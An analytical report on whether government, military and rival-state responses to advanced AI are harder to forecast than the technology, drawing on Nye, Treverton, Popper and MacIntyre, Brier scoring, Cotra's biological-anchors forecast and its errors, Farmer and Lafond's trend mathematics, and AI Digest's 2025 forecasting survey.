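# Why political, military and adversary responses to advanced AI are harder to forecast than the technology

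## What is being forecast, and the arguments on each side

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) fall roughly into two groups. Some concern the technology, such as how much computing power companies will put into training new models, how fast chips and methods will improve, and what the finished systems will be able to do. Others concern how people will respond, such as whether a legislature will pass a law, a public will turn against data centres, an armed force will give AI a larger role, or a rival state will copy a model or sabotage the company building it. Here, *response* means any decision that a government, public, armed force or rival state takes because of AI's progress or its effects.

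People often say that political, military and adversary responses to advanced AI are harder to forecast than the technology itself. Whether they are right matters for planning, because most plans depend on forecasts of both. A company's safety timetable, for instance, makes assumptions about what its models will be able to do and whether a government will step in. There are good arguments on each side, and the people making them are often addressing quite different questions.

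### Quantities, secrets and mysteries

A forecaster can plot past estimates of the computing power used to train each year's largest AI model and extend the line. This is *trend extrapolation*, forecasting a measured quantity by extending its past rate of change. The scatter of past points around the line gives a rough idea of how wrong the forecast may be. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) cites successes of this method in computer hardware, which has long improved at a regular rate, and in chess, where Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best programs since 1965 and correctly predicted in their 1995 textbook that a machine would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Algorithmic progress*, the fall over time in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance, is harder to measure but can be extrapolated in the same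 way.

The number of advanced chips that a rival state holds is a different kind of unknown, because the number exists today and somebody may well know it but is keeping it hidden. Intelligence agencies call this a secret. Joseph Nye, a political scientist who had recently chaired the US National Intelligence Council, explained the term to a commission on American intelligence. *Testimony of Joseph Nye* (Nye, 1996) defines secrets as things one can steal, such as the size of the warhead on the Soviet SS-20 missile. It contrasts them with mysteries, which can't be stolen because the people one would steal from don't know the answer either. Nye's example of a mystery was whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in Russia a year later.

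Whether a government will restrict a particular AI model next year is a mystery in Nye's sense. A spy who read every file in the ministry would learn the options, and perhaps which way the minister leans, but not the decision, because nobody has made it yet.

Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the same council, makes nearly the same distinction in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*, using the terms "puzzles" and "mysteries". A puzzle has an answer, even if outsiders cannot find it, while the answer to a mystery depends on the future interaction of many factors, some of them unknown. More information usually helps with a puzzle but may only add noise to a mystery, where the best an analyst can do is identify the critical factors and judge how they have interacted before.

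Treverton's examples also suggest that the line between puzzles and mysteries is not sharp. American agencies treated the question of Iraq's nuclear and chemical weapons as a puzzle and got it wrong. Had they treated it as a mystery, he suggests, they might have asked whether Saddam Hussein feared his neighbours enough to boast of weapons he didn't have. Analysts could misjudge a rival's chip stock in the same way, because the number is a fact but the evidence for it comes through people with reasons to inflate or hide it. Treverton makes a similar point about oil. A well holds a certain amount, but how much anyone pumps out depends on price. Every point on a chart of training compute likewise reflects somebody's decision to spend money, though the trend can look like a fact of nature.

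### How to score a forecast

Dardaman and Gupta (2023), in *Asking Better Questions*, divide forecasting into three steps: define a question with clear criteria for settling it, submit a number, and evaluate the number once the answer is in. The usual tool for the last step is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions:

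$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A forecast can be scored by squaring the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.9 to "the largest training run of the year will pass a certain size" and 0.3 to "the government will restrict a model this year", and both happen. The scores are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, for an average of 0.25. A forecaster who gave 0.5 to both would also average 0.25. The average hides the difference between a good technology forecast and a bad political one, so a fair test has to score the two kinds of forecast separately.

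Political forecasts can score better than technology forecasts merely because the events they cover are rare. Forecasters often start from a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurred within a *reference class*, the set of past cases they take to resemble the current one. If restrictions come in 5% of years, a forecaster who says 5% every year will average a Brier score of 0.0475 (lower is better) without knowing anything else about politics. A technology forecaster asked about a threshold that really has even odds of being reached cannot expect to beat 0.25, which is about five times worse. The useful comparison is how far each forecaster beats the base rate for their own kind of question.

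Some statements about the future are hard to score. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event assuming another has happened, and nobody can score it unless that assumption comes true. Dardaman and Gupta describe work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock's team to map uncertainties about AI into trees of these conditional questions. A *scenario* is a detailed story of one possible future. The detail makes it vivid, but it need not include a probability, so it is hard to say when it has failed.

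### Why responses might be harder

One argument is that political decisions are harder to forecast because fewer people make them. Suppose 10,000 firms each have an independent 30% chance of buying a new kind of chip this year. The share that buys will nearly always be within about one percentage point of 30%, because the individual decisions average out. If a single president has a 30% chance of restricting a model, there is only one decision, so no averaging makes the outcome more predictable. How strongly this separates politics from technology is less clear than it looks, because a few companies pay for the largest training runs and watch each other closely, so their decisions may not average out either.

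Opponents are also harder to forecast than technology because they adapt to what the defender does, while the laws of physics stay the same when an engineer works out what they permit. This is an example of *strategic interaction*, in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to choose. Treverton observes that terrorists shape themselves to the gaps in a country's defences, so the threat depends partly on the defender. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 used aircraft because they had found gaps in aviation security. A state barred from buying the chips it wants will also look for gaps, and closing one changes where it tries next.

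Publishing a forecast can make it wrong even without an opponent. A *reflexive forecast* changes the outcome because the people it describes learn of it. If well-regarded forecasters put a 70% chance on a ban, the company concerned may lobby harder or release its model early. A warning that frightens a government into acting may look like a mistake afterwards. Technology forecasts can be reflexive too, though the best-known example helped the forecast come true. Gordon Moore noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was following a smooth curve. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that the curve predicted progress so well that the semiconductor industry's trade association wrote it into a formal roadmap, which firms could then plan to follow. Reflexivity seems to reduce accuracy most when the people reading a forecast want to avoid the outcome it predicts.

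Perhaps the most obvious difficulty is the shortage of comparable cases. If a forecaster finds four similar past episodes, and the response being forecast occurred in one of them, the base rate is 25%. But with so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 81%. Another forecaster might also have picked four different episodes. Any one case belongs to many reference classes with different base rates, and the data give no grounds for choosing among them. This is called the *reference-class problem*, and it is worst for events with no close precedent, such as a US government takeover of advanced AI development.

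The last argument is that forecasting a response to AI also requires forecasting the technology. A government's reaction depends on what AI turns out to do, so a forecaster has to be right about both. The following example uses invented numbers for how likely each of three capability paths is, and how likely a government would be to impose some restriction in each case.

| Capability path | Weight | Chance of restriction on that path | Weight × chance |
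|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| Fast | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.120 |
| All paths | 1.0 | | 0.235 |

The overall chance of a restriction is 0.235. If the forecaster learns that the fast path is real, that settles the technology question, and the chance of a restriction rises to 0.6, which is close to a coin toss.

The Brier score can be used to measure how much of the difficulty comes from each source. A forecaster who states the true probability *p* can expect a score of *p*(1 − *p*), so with no knowledge of the path the expected score is 0.235 × 0.765, or about 0.180. With perfect knowledge of the path it is 0.0475, 0.16 or 0.24, depending on the path, for a weighted average of about 0.142. Perfect foresight about the technology would therefore remove only about a fifth of the expected error. It helps most on the fast path, where a forecaster who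 still said 0.235 could expect a score of about 0.373 and one who knew the path could expect 0.24, which is barely better than the 0.25 that anyone gets by saying 0.5.

The result depends on the numbers chosen. If the government were certain to act on the fast path and certain not to act on the others, knowing the technology's path would remove all of the error in forecasting the response. If the chance of a restriction were 0.05 on every path, the response would be easy to forecast however uncertain the technology was. So the response's dependence on the technology doesn't by itself prove that the response is harder to forecast. That depends on how much doubt remains about the response once the technology is known, which only a record of actual forecasts can show.

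Technical forecasts also depend on political events. Nye told the commission that Iran, working with what it had at home, might need about ten years to build a nuclear weapon. That was a fairly clear technical projection, but when the Soviet Union broke up, nuclear material and expertise might suddenly have reached the black market, and the estimate might have needed dramatic revision. Forecasts of computing power similarly rest on unstated assumptions about export controls, electricity permits and wars.

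### Popper's argument, and the forecast that nothing changes

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a reason to think that technology is harder to forecast than the responses to it. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, he argued against the belief that history has stages which a social scientist can foresee. According to the essay *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper wrote in his 1957 preface that he had at first shown only that historicism was a poor method, and had since found a refutation on strictly logical grounds. He argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge, so nobody can predict the future course of history.

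The argument depends most on its second step, which the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre explains in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he credits to Popper. A person in the Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When asked what a wheel is, the person describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so invents it. Anyone who predicts a radically new idea in enough detail already has the idea. MacIntyre limits the point to what is *radically* new. People could foresee flying machines because they already had the concepts of a bird and a machine and only needed to combine them.

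This argument has some force for AI. A forecaster in 2010 could not have described the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's large language models, without designing it. Restricting an AI model requires no new concept, because governments have long banned, licensed, taxed and delayed products, and the ministries that would do it already exist. On this view, the political forecaster chooses among known options, while the technology forecaster has to guess at things nobody has invented yet.

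The argument falls short when it moves from the content of discoveries to their pace. A forecaster who can't say what the next improvement in training will be can still be fairly sure that improvements will keep coming at about the usual rate. MacIntyre himself says that putting more qualified scientists on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely, and he lists this among the regularities that make social life predictable. He also offers a proof from mathematical logic that nobody could write a program to predict which open theorems mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. The proof seems to show less than he wants, because it relies on Church's theorem, which rules out only a procedure that decides correctly for every formula. Forecasters offer only odds, and the theorem doesn't rule out a program that gets some formulas right or puts sensible odds on them.

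Popper's point holds best for capabilities, meaning what a given amount of computing power will allow a machine to do. Forecasts of capabilities were poor for a long time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues judged in 2020 that most earlier attempts to forecast AI progress had not been very effective, with chess the exception. They thought this might be because forecasters had mostly tried to predict "machine intelligence" in general, for which nobody had a measure. So spending and chips may be easy to forecast, but the capabilities they produce much less so.

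The other contrary argument, which is more modest but may be stronger, is that "nothing changes" is a very good forecast in politics. Most bills die, most threatened wars do not start, and most leaders who hold office in January still hold it in December. Changing a law requires many people to agree, and any of them can stall it. The forecast works even for Nye's own example of a mystery. Yeltsin won re-election in July 1996 and was still president the following January, so a forecaster with no knowledge of Russia who had put 0.8 on "no change" would have scored 0.04. Technology has no equally simple forecast. Predicting that next year's models will use the same computing power as this year's has usually been wrong, so the forecaster has to estimate a rate of growth.

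There is also evidence that people can do better than lazy forecasting. In 2011 the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began a four-year forecasting tournament on geopolitical and economic questions. According to Dardaman and Gupta, volunteers recruited by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers easily won in a field of more than 25,000 forecasters and also beat professional intelligence analysts. Tetlock and Mellers had picked the top 2% and put them in teams. If political events were mostly random, nobody should have stayed on top for long.

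Both findings have roughly the same limit, which is the length of time they cover. A four-year tournament can only score questions that close within four years, and a forecast of "no change" becomes less reliable over longer periods. If a restriction has an independent 5% chance of being imposed each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 40%. Under squared-error scoring, a forecaster who says 5% every year gets a tiny penalty in each year without a restriction and a penalty of 0.9025 in a year with one. The average score may be acceptable to a student of politics, but the forecasts are close to useless to someone who needs to know which year the restriction will come.

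### MacIntyre's sources of unpredictability

Conceptual innovation is one of four sources of unpredictability that MacIntyre finds in human affairs, and the other three have more to do with people than with inventions. One of these is that a person who has not made up her mind cannot predict what she will choose. An observer has the same problem, because his own undecided choices may change hers.

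Another source of unpredictability is that social life resembles a game. Each side must predict what the other will predict about its predictions, and so on. Each also gains by misleading the other, which misleads outside observers too. The players are usually in several games at once. In MacIntyre's example of a wage negotiation, some union leaders need a job after retirement and a government official is thinking of running for office. Often nobody knows in advance who the players will be. MacIntyre cites a 1968 computer simulation of the Vietnam War by Jeffrey Milstein and William Mitchell, who relied on official American figures that later turned out to be false. The Tet offensive, a surprise attack that year by North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, then contradicted their predictions. The remaining source is accident, such as Napoleon's cold at Waterloo.

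MacIntyre gives as much room to what makes people predictable as to what makes them unpredictable. People keep to schedules, they show statistical regularities, and nature and society constrain them in ways that others can learn. He reports an experiment in which the economist Thomas Schelling asked a hundred people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in Manhattan if the two couldn't confer. More than eighty chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. Trying to guess each other's choices made them more predictable because they all wanted to meet. Strategic interaction is hard to forecast mainly when someone gains by surprising others, and a regulator who wants companies to comply usually gains by being predictable.

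MacIntyre thought that computers which deliberated and competed as people do would face all four limits. If he was right, better machine forecasters will not by themselves solve the problem. He did not claim to know how large the limits are. He suggested keeping careful records of predictive errors and studying them, and he guessed that the errors would not be random.

Eight cases make a start on such a record for AI, and each bears on a different part of the dispute:

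- A 2020 forecast of computing power and algorithmic progress is a test of trend extrapolation on its home ground.
- Surveys that put technology questions and reaction questions to the same people hold the forecaster constant, so any difference in error must come from something else, most likely the questions.
- Two detailed scenarios, checked against events, mix technical and political claims in one story, and one can see which claims went wrong first.
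- Whether the US government will run advanced AI development is a test of how far base rates can go when every precedent is arguable.
- US chip export controls brought replies from China, and are the best place to look for the cost of an adapting opponent.
- AI laws in the United States and the European Union put "nothing changes" to the test, including its less obvious cousin, a law that passes and then slips.
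- A *crisis game* is an exercise in which people play decision-makers facing an invented emergency. Comparing a simulated AI crisis with a real one shows whether play tells us anything about what a few people do under pressure.
- Forecasts of nuclear spread have had decades to come true or fail, long enough to ask whether the warnings themselves changed the outcome. Forecasts of sabotage between AI rivals borrow much of the same reasoning and have had hardly any time at all.

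## A 2020 forecast of computing power and algorithmic progress

The best-known trend-based forecast of AI is now old enough to check, so it can help test whether technology is easier to forecast than the responses to it. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone would be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI). Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes TAI as AI that brings about a change as impressive as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody can score Cotra's date yet, but she based it mostly on measurable quantities that people can check one at a time.

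### How the inputs combine into a date

Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020, and when anyone would be able to afford it. Researchers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

To estimate how much computation would be required, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some amount is enough. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, explains in *Grokking bioanchors* that it isn't obvious what counts as "training" a brain, so she used six hypotheses, the "biological anchors". One counts the computation a brain does in a human lifetime, and another counts the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP. The rest start from the size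 of the genome or the computing power of the brain, with separate versions for tasks that take seconds, weeks or years. Her weighted mixture of the six covers more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*.

What people can afford depends on three further inputs: how much a developer will spend on one training run, how much computation a dollar buys, and algorithmic progress. If all three grow steadily, the number of years until someone can afford the run is

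$$T = \frac{\log_{10}(R/C_0)}{\log_{10}(s \cdot h \cdot a)}$$

where *R* is the computation required with 2020 methods, *C*₀ is the size of the largest run in 2020, and *s*, *h* and *a* are the yearly multiples for spending, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency.

Hadshar lists Cotra's forecasts in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra thought a $20 million training run likely by the end of 2020 and expected a $1 billion one by 2025, so spending would grow about 2.2-fold a year. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, so a dollar would buy 1.32 times as much each year. The computation needed for a fixed result would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, a gain of roughly 1.3-fold a year. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 3.7-fold a year, close to the 3.6 that Alexander (2026) attributes to her in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.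 After 2025 she expected spending to double only every 2.5 years, which lowers the combined growth to about 2.3-fold a year.

Alexander puts the gap at about 12 orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6-fold a year covers 2.8 of them in the five years to 2025. The remaining 9.2 take another 26 years at the slower rate, which gives a date of 2051. Cotra's own median was 2050. Her full model, which used the whole distribution of requirements instead of a single number, gave an 8% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

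### Spending and prices

Alexander concludes that Cotra came close on spending and price, which seems mostly right. Her forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 was probably a little high. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (Crox, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train. That is 40% of her forecast but above her conservative figure of $300 million, a good result for a quantity she expected to grow fifty-fold.

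Superforecasters, people with excellent records in tournaments like the one IARPA ran, did worse than Cotra on the same question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a group of them how much the most expensive training run would cost by the end of 2024, and their median answer was $35 million. Hadshar found that, by Epoch AI's estimates, the cost had already passed this in 2023. The superforecasters had two more years of data than Cotra and a shorter period to forecast. Many of them multiplied current costs by a modest factor, while Cotra asked how much cash the large technology companies had and what they might gain by spending it. Predicting little change seems to work well in politics, judging by the record of "nothing changes", but here it produced a bad forecast. With the superforecasters' median inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of around 2090.

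Cotra forecast that computing power per dollar would grow 32% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports growth of 49% a year since 2023, so her forecast was somewhat pessimistic. There was almost no growth until mid-2024, and then computing power per dollar roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. A forecaster who looked only at 2023 would therefore have called her forecast optimistic.

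However, the spending forecast can be called close only for the years to 2025. Cotra expected spending to grow 1.32-fold a year from 2025 onwards, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training the largest models has risen 3.5-fold a year. Spending can't keep rising that fast for very long, so the slowdown she forecast will presumably come, but her timing looks wrong.

### Why the algorithm figure was wrong

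The large error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, but Alexander reports that the measured figure was about 200%, or a threefold gain each year. She based most of her estimate on one paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who studied a single task, sorting photographs in a collection called ImageNet. They retrained six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and recorded how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The 2019 network needed 44 times less than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year.

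Cotra then assumed that progress towards TAI would be slower than this, because she reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow task with a clear benchmark but not for TAI. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment, and that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

The adjustment went in the wrong direction. If she had kept the ImageNet rate, her estimate would have been 68% against an actual 200%, and the gap would have been about 30% smaller on a logarithmic scale. The other 70% of the gap came from the choice of task. Alexander argues that matching AlexNet was an easy target on which researchers had already found most of the savings, while many remained to be found at the frontier of AI.

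Later work suggests a more specific mechanism, which is that some improvements are worth more in larger training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment comparing a modern transformer with the type of language network it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If so, measuring progress by how little computing power is needed to match a small network from 2012 will miss much of it.

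The table below uses the simplified calculation to show how much each error matters. The corrected rate for computation is 3.6-fold growth a year, which Alexander takes from Epoch AI's data. The table applies this rate until 2030 and Cotra's slower growth after that.

| Rates used | Date at which 12 orders of magnitude are covered |
|---|---|
| Cotra's own | 2051 |
| Computation corrected, algorithms as she assumed | 2045 |
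| Algorithms corrected, computation as she assumed | 2035 |
| Both corrected | 2032 |

Correcting the algorithm figure alone moves the date by 16 years, and correcting the computation figure alone moves it by six. This supports Alexander's view that one badly estimated number caused most of the forecast's error.

His account of the recalculation is slightly oversimplified. He says that putting Epoch AI's numbers into a later version of the model, by the researcher Tom Davidson, gives AGI (artificial general intelligence) in 2030. Crox, who did the work, reports that the new growth rates by themselves only move the date from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, he also cut the computation required to train AGI from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, on the grounds that the systems of 2024 could already do perhaps 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He calls that change the more debatable of the two.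 The computation required is also the input nobody can check, because nobody has trained an AGI yet.

When Alexander says that Cotra's date was twenty years too late, he is comparing it with what people in the field now expect, which is another forecast. If TAI arrives in 2050, her median will have been very accurate, and her error on algorithms will have been cancelled by some other error. Correcting one input in hindsight can also mislead, because a forecaster who had found a much faster rate of algorithmic progress in 2020 might have doubted the early date it implied and adjusted something else.

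The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that an elaborate model can depend on one or two weakly supported numbers, and gave Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress as an example. Two years after the forecast, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also objected that she had used single values instead of ranges for the price and efficiency trends, which made the final answer look more certain than it was. Cotra had put most of her effort into estimating the computation required, and a forecaster planning the same project today would probably put more into those trends.

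The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a deeper objection, similar to Popper's. He expected some new approach to AI to make the whole calculation irrelevant, which no estimate of "algorithmic progress" could capture. According to Alexander, that hasn't happened so far. The closest thing to it came in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. So Popper's argument doesn't explain Cotra's error, since she didn't need to foresee the content of any discovery. She went wrong by taking the rate she needed from the wrong series.

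### The mathematics of extending a trend

A good trend forecast should come with an error range, and Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide it should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Each year the log cost changes by a fixed amount μ plus a random shock *n*, which has mean zero and standard deviation *K*. The shocks are permanent, so if one raises the cost above its trend, later changes start from that higher cost and the cost does not tend to return to the old trend.

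The forecaster doesn't know μ and has to estimate it from the average of *m* past yearly changes. To forecast τ years ahead, she multiplies that average by τ and adds it to today's value. Two things can then go wrong. There will be τ new shocks, each with variance *K*², which together contribute *K*²τ. The estimated slope is also slightly off, with variance *K*²/*m*, and because the forecaster multiplies the slope by τ, this contributes *K*²τ²/*m*. The variance of the forecast error is the sum of the two:

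$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error}) = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

When the forecaster must also estimate *K* from the same data, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated *K*², grows by a further factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is close to 1 unless *m* is small.

For solar panels, for example, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in price, with a drift of −0.10 and *K* = 0.15. The expected change in log price over ten years is −1.0, so the central forecast is e⁻¹, or 37%, of today's price. The variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/33) = 0.0225 × 13.03 = 0.293, and the standard deviation is 0.54. The range within two standard deviations is 12% to 109% of today's price. The forecaster can be fairly sure that prices will fall (there is about a 3% chance that they won't) but has only a rough idea of how far.

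Even this range is too narrow. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies from past dates, using only earlier data and looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Their corrected version widens the solar range to between 9% and 158% of today's price, and raises to about 8% the chance that the price does not fall.

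The results still strongly support technology forecasting, because one simple rule, applied without any knowledge of chemistry or electronics, gave usable error ranges for products as different as transistors and polystyrene. But Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 from a set of 66, dropping 13 that showed no significant improvement over the full record. These included nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, and a forecaster in 1970 could not have known to exclude it.

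Technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily. The cost of transistors fell at a log rate of 0.50 a year, with a *K* of 0.24. DNA sequencing improved fastest in the set. Its cost fell at a log rate of 0.84 a year with a *K* of 0.83, so an ordinary shock could more than double the cost or cut it by more than half. Most of the AI trends are faster than both of these.

Cotra's figure for algorithms looks fragile by this standard. She was forecasting about 30 years ahead from ImageNet data that covered seven years of change. The bracket in the formula becomes 30 + 900/7, or about 159, and the second term makes up 81% of it, so most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the slope. The formula also understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that the past data measure the thing being forecast, and hers came from a different task.

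### Current growth rates

The estimates for training computation are the firmest. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. This is consistent with annual growth of 3.5-fold in costs and 1.49-fold in computation per dollar, which multiply to 5.2-fold. Alexander's comparison uses a lower figure, 3.6-fold, which partly reflects companies' plans for the next few years.

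Estimates of algorithmic progress are much further apart. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar estimates, in which the computation needed for a given result halves every 6 to 8 months, a gain of roughly threefold to fourfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly gain of 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. It counts improvements made after the main training run, and it measures how little computation later developers need to match a level already reached.

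Across the studies reviewed in Epoch AI's essay, the error bars on algorithmic progress run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Companies rarely publish how much computation they used, benchmarks stop being informative within a few years, and much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. The essay's own guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold, and it acknowledges that this guess is unstable. Cotra's 1.3-fold is below that interval, so it was almost certainly too low, but the threefold rate used to correct it is quite uncertain.

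The third trend is the length of task that AI can complete. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, fits one dataset from three starting years and puts the doubling time at about seven months since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version, which counts only tasks that a model completes 80% of the time.

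| Quantity | Growth per year | Where the spread comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 4× to 6× | Statistical error |
| Algorithmic progress | 2× to 50× | Missing data, and disagreement about what to count |
| Task length | 3.3× to 17× | Choice of starting year |

If growth is between fourfold and sixfold a year, the total after five years is uncertain by a factor of about eight. With a range of twofold to 50-fold a year, the total could be anywhere from 32-fold to about 300-million-fold, which is too wide to treat as a trend with known error.

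Choosing a starting year is a small version of the reference-class problem. The older data are misleading if the change in 2024 was permanent, while the newer data are misleading if it was a one-off gain from teaching models to reason, and there isn't enough data to tell which. METR has also warned that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, a level that the best model it had tested reached in the spring of 2026.

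### What the trends take for granted

The shocks in Farmer and Lafond's model reflect whatever happened to a technology in the past, including wars and regulation. This handles small disturbances well, but it works less well for a decision that has no counterpart in the data. The AI data series are only a few years long and come from a period when governments mostly let developers build.

Decisions about who can get chips could affect how fast training computation grows. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, about half the growth rate of the largest training runs. If both rates continue, each new run will have to last longer or use a bigger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in training computation to longer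 runs, which could reach a full year around 2029 and probably won't get much longer. After that, growth will depend even more on access to chips, which export controls are partly intended to determine.

A refused permit or a slow grid connection can also delay a training run by a noticeable fraction of the forecast period, since a data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million American homes, takes about two years to build. *Epoch impact report 2025* summarises a study for Google DeepMind in which Epoch AI looked at possible bottlenecks up to 2030 and judged that each could probably be overcome. That seems a reasonable judgement about engineering and money, but it is partly a forecast of what local authorities, utilities and voters will accept.

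Companies can also choose to stop. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August 2026, as it described in *Path to Astra* the following month. Crox assumes in his central scenario that growth will slow from 2025 as money gets tighter, and he writes that regulation could slow or stop anything he forecasts for 2028. The superforecasters Hadshar studied said that a war over Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, could push prices up.

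A response that limits computing power might also slow algorithmic progress. If the best methods only show their full value in very large training runs, capping the size of those runs would also limit the gains from the methods, and both trends would slow. Errors that Cotra's formula treats as separate would then all be in the same direction.

Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three, and that the cost of making electricity cleaner and safer has affected its price. Part of the error therefore came from failing to foresee what the public and its regulators would demand. A forecast that training computation will keep growing fivefold a year until 2030 also rests on an assumption about those demands, and the trend line does not give the probability that the assumption will hold.

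## Surveys that asked the same people about technology and reactions

Cotra's 2020 forecast covered only technology, so it can't show whether responses are harder to forecast. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, came close to asking one group of people about both technology and responses when it had them forecast the year ahead at the end of 2024.

### AI Digest's survey for 2025

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, count 421 respondents after filtering the data. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every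 task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

Five of the eleven questions asked for the best AI score at the end of 2025 on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. Another asked about the revenue of three AI companies, and another about public concern. In the fifth column of the table, 1 means that forecasters got the size of the change right, and a higher figure means that they expected too much change. The last column covers the roughly one-third of respondents who also gave a range they thought 80% likely to contain the answer.

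| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast change ÷ actual change | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.3 | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 | 86% |
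| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 | 77% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.44 | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 6.6 | 73% |

Forecasters expected the RE-Bench score to rise by 0.50, and it rose by 0.53. They expected public concern to rise by about 1.6 percentage points, but it rose by about a quarter of a point, so the forecast rise was nearly seven times the actual rise. It was almost nine times the actual rise if the starting point is instead the March to December 2024 average of 0.45%.

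The benchmark forecasts were a little less impressive than they look. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was well below the final result, and the median made afterwards was somewhat above it, so the near-perfect overall figure combines two errors in opposite directions. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 had already scored 71.7%, and the forecast change from that score was about 1.8 times too large.

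Of the five benchmarks, respondents forecast Cybench least accurately, partly because they misjudged how AI companies would behave. Epoch AI read respondents' reasons and found that many expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on hacking tasks because these would attract scrutiny, but the companies did report them.

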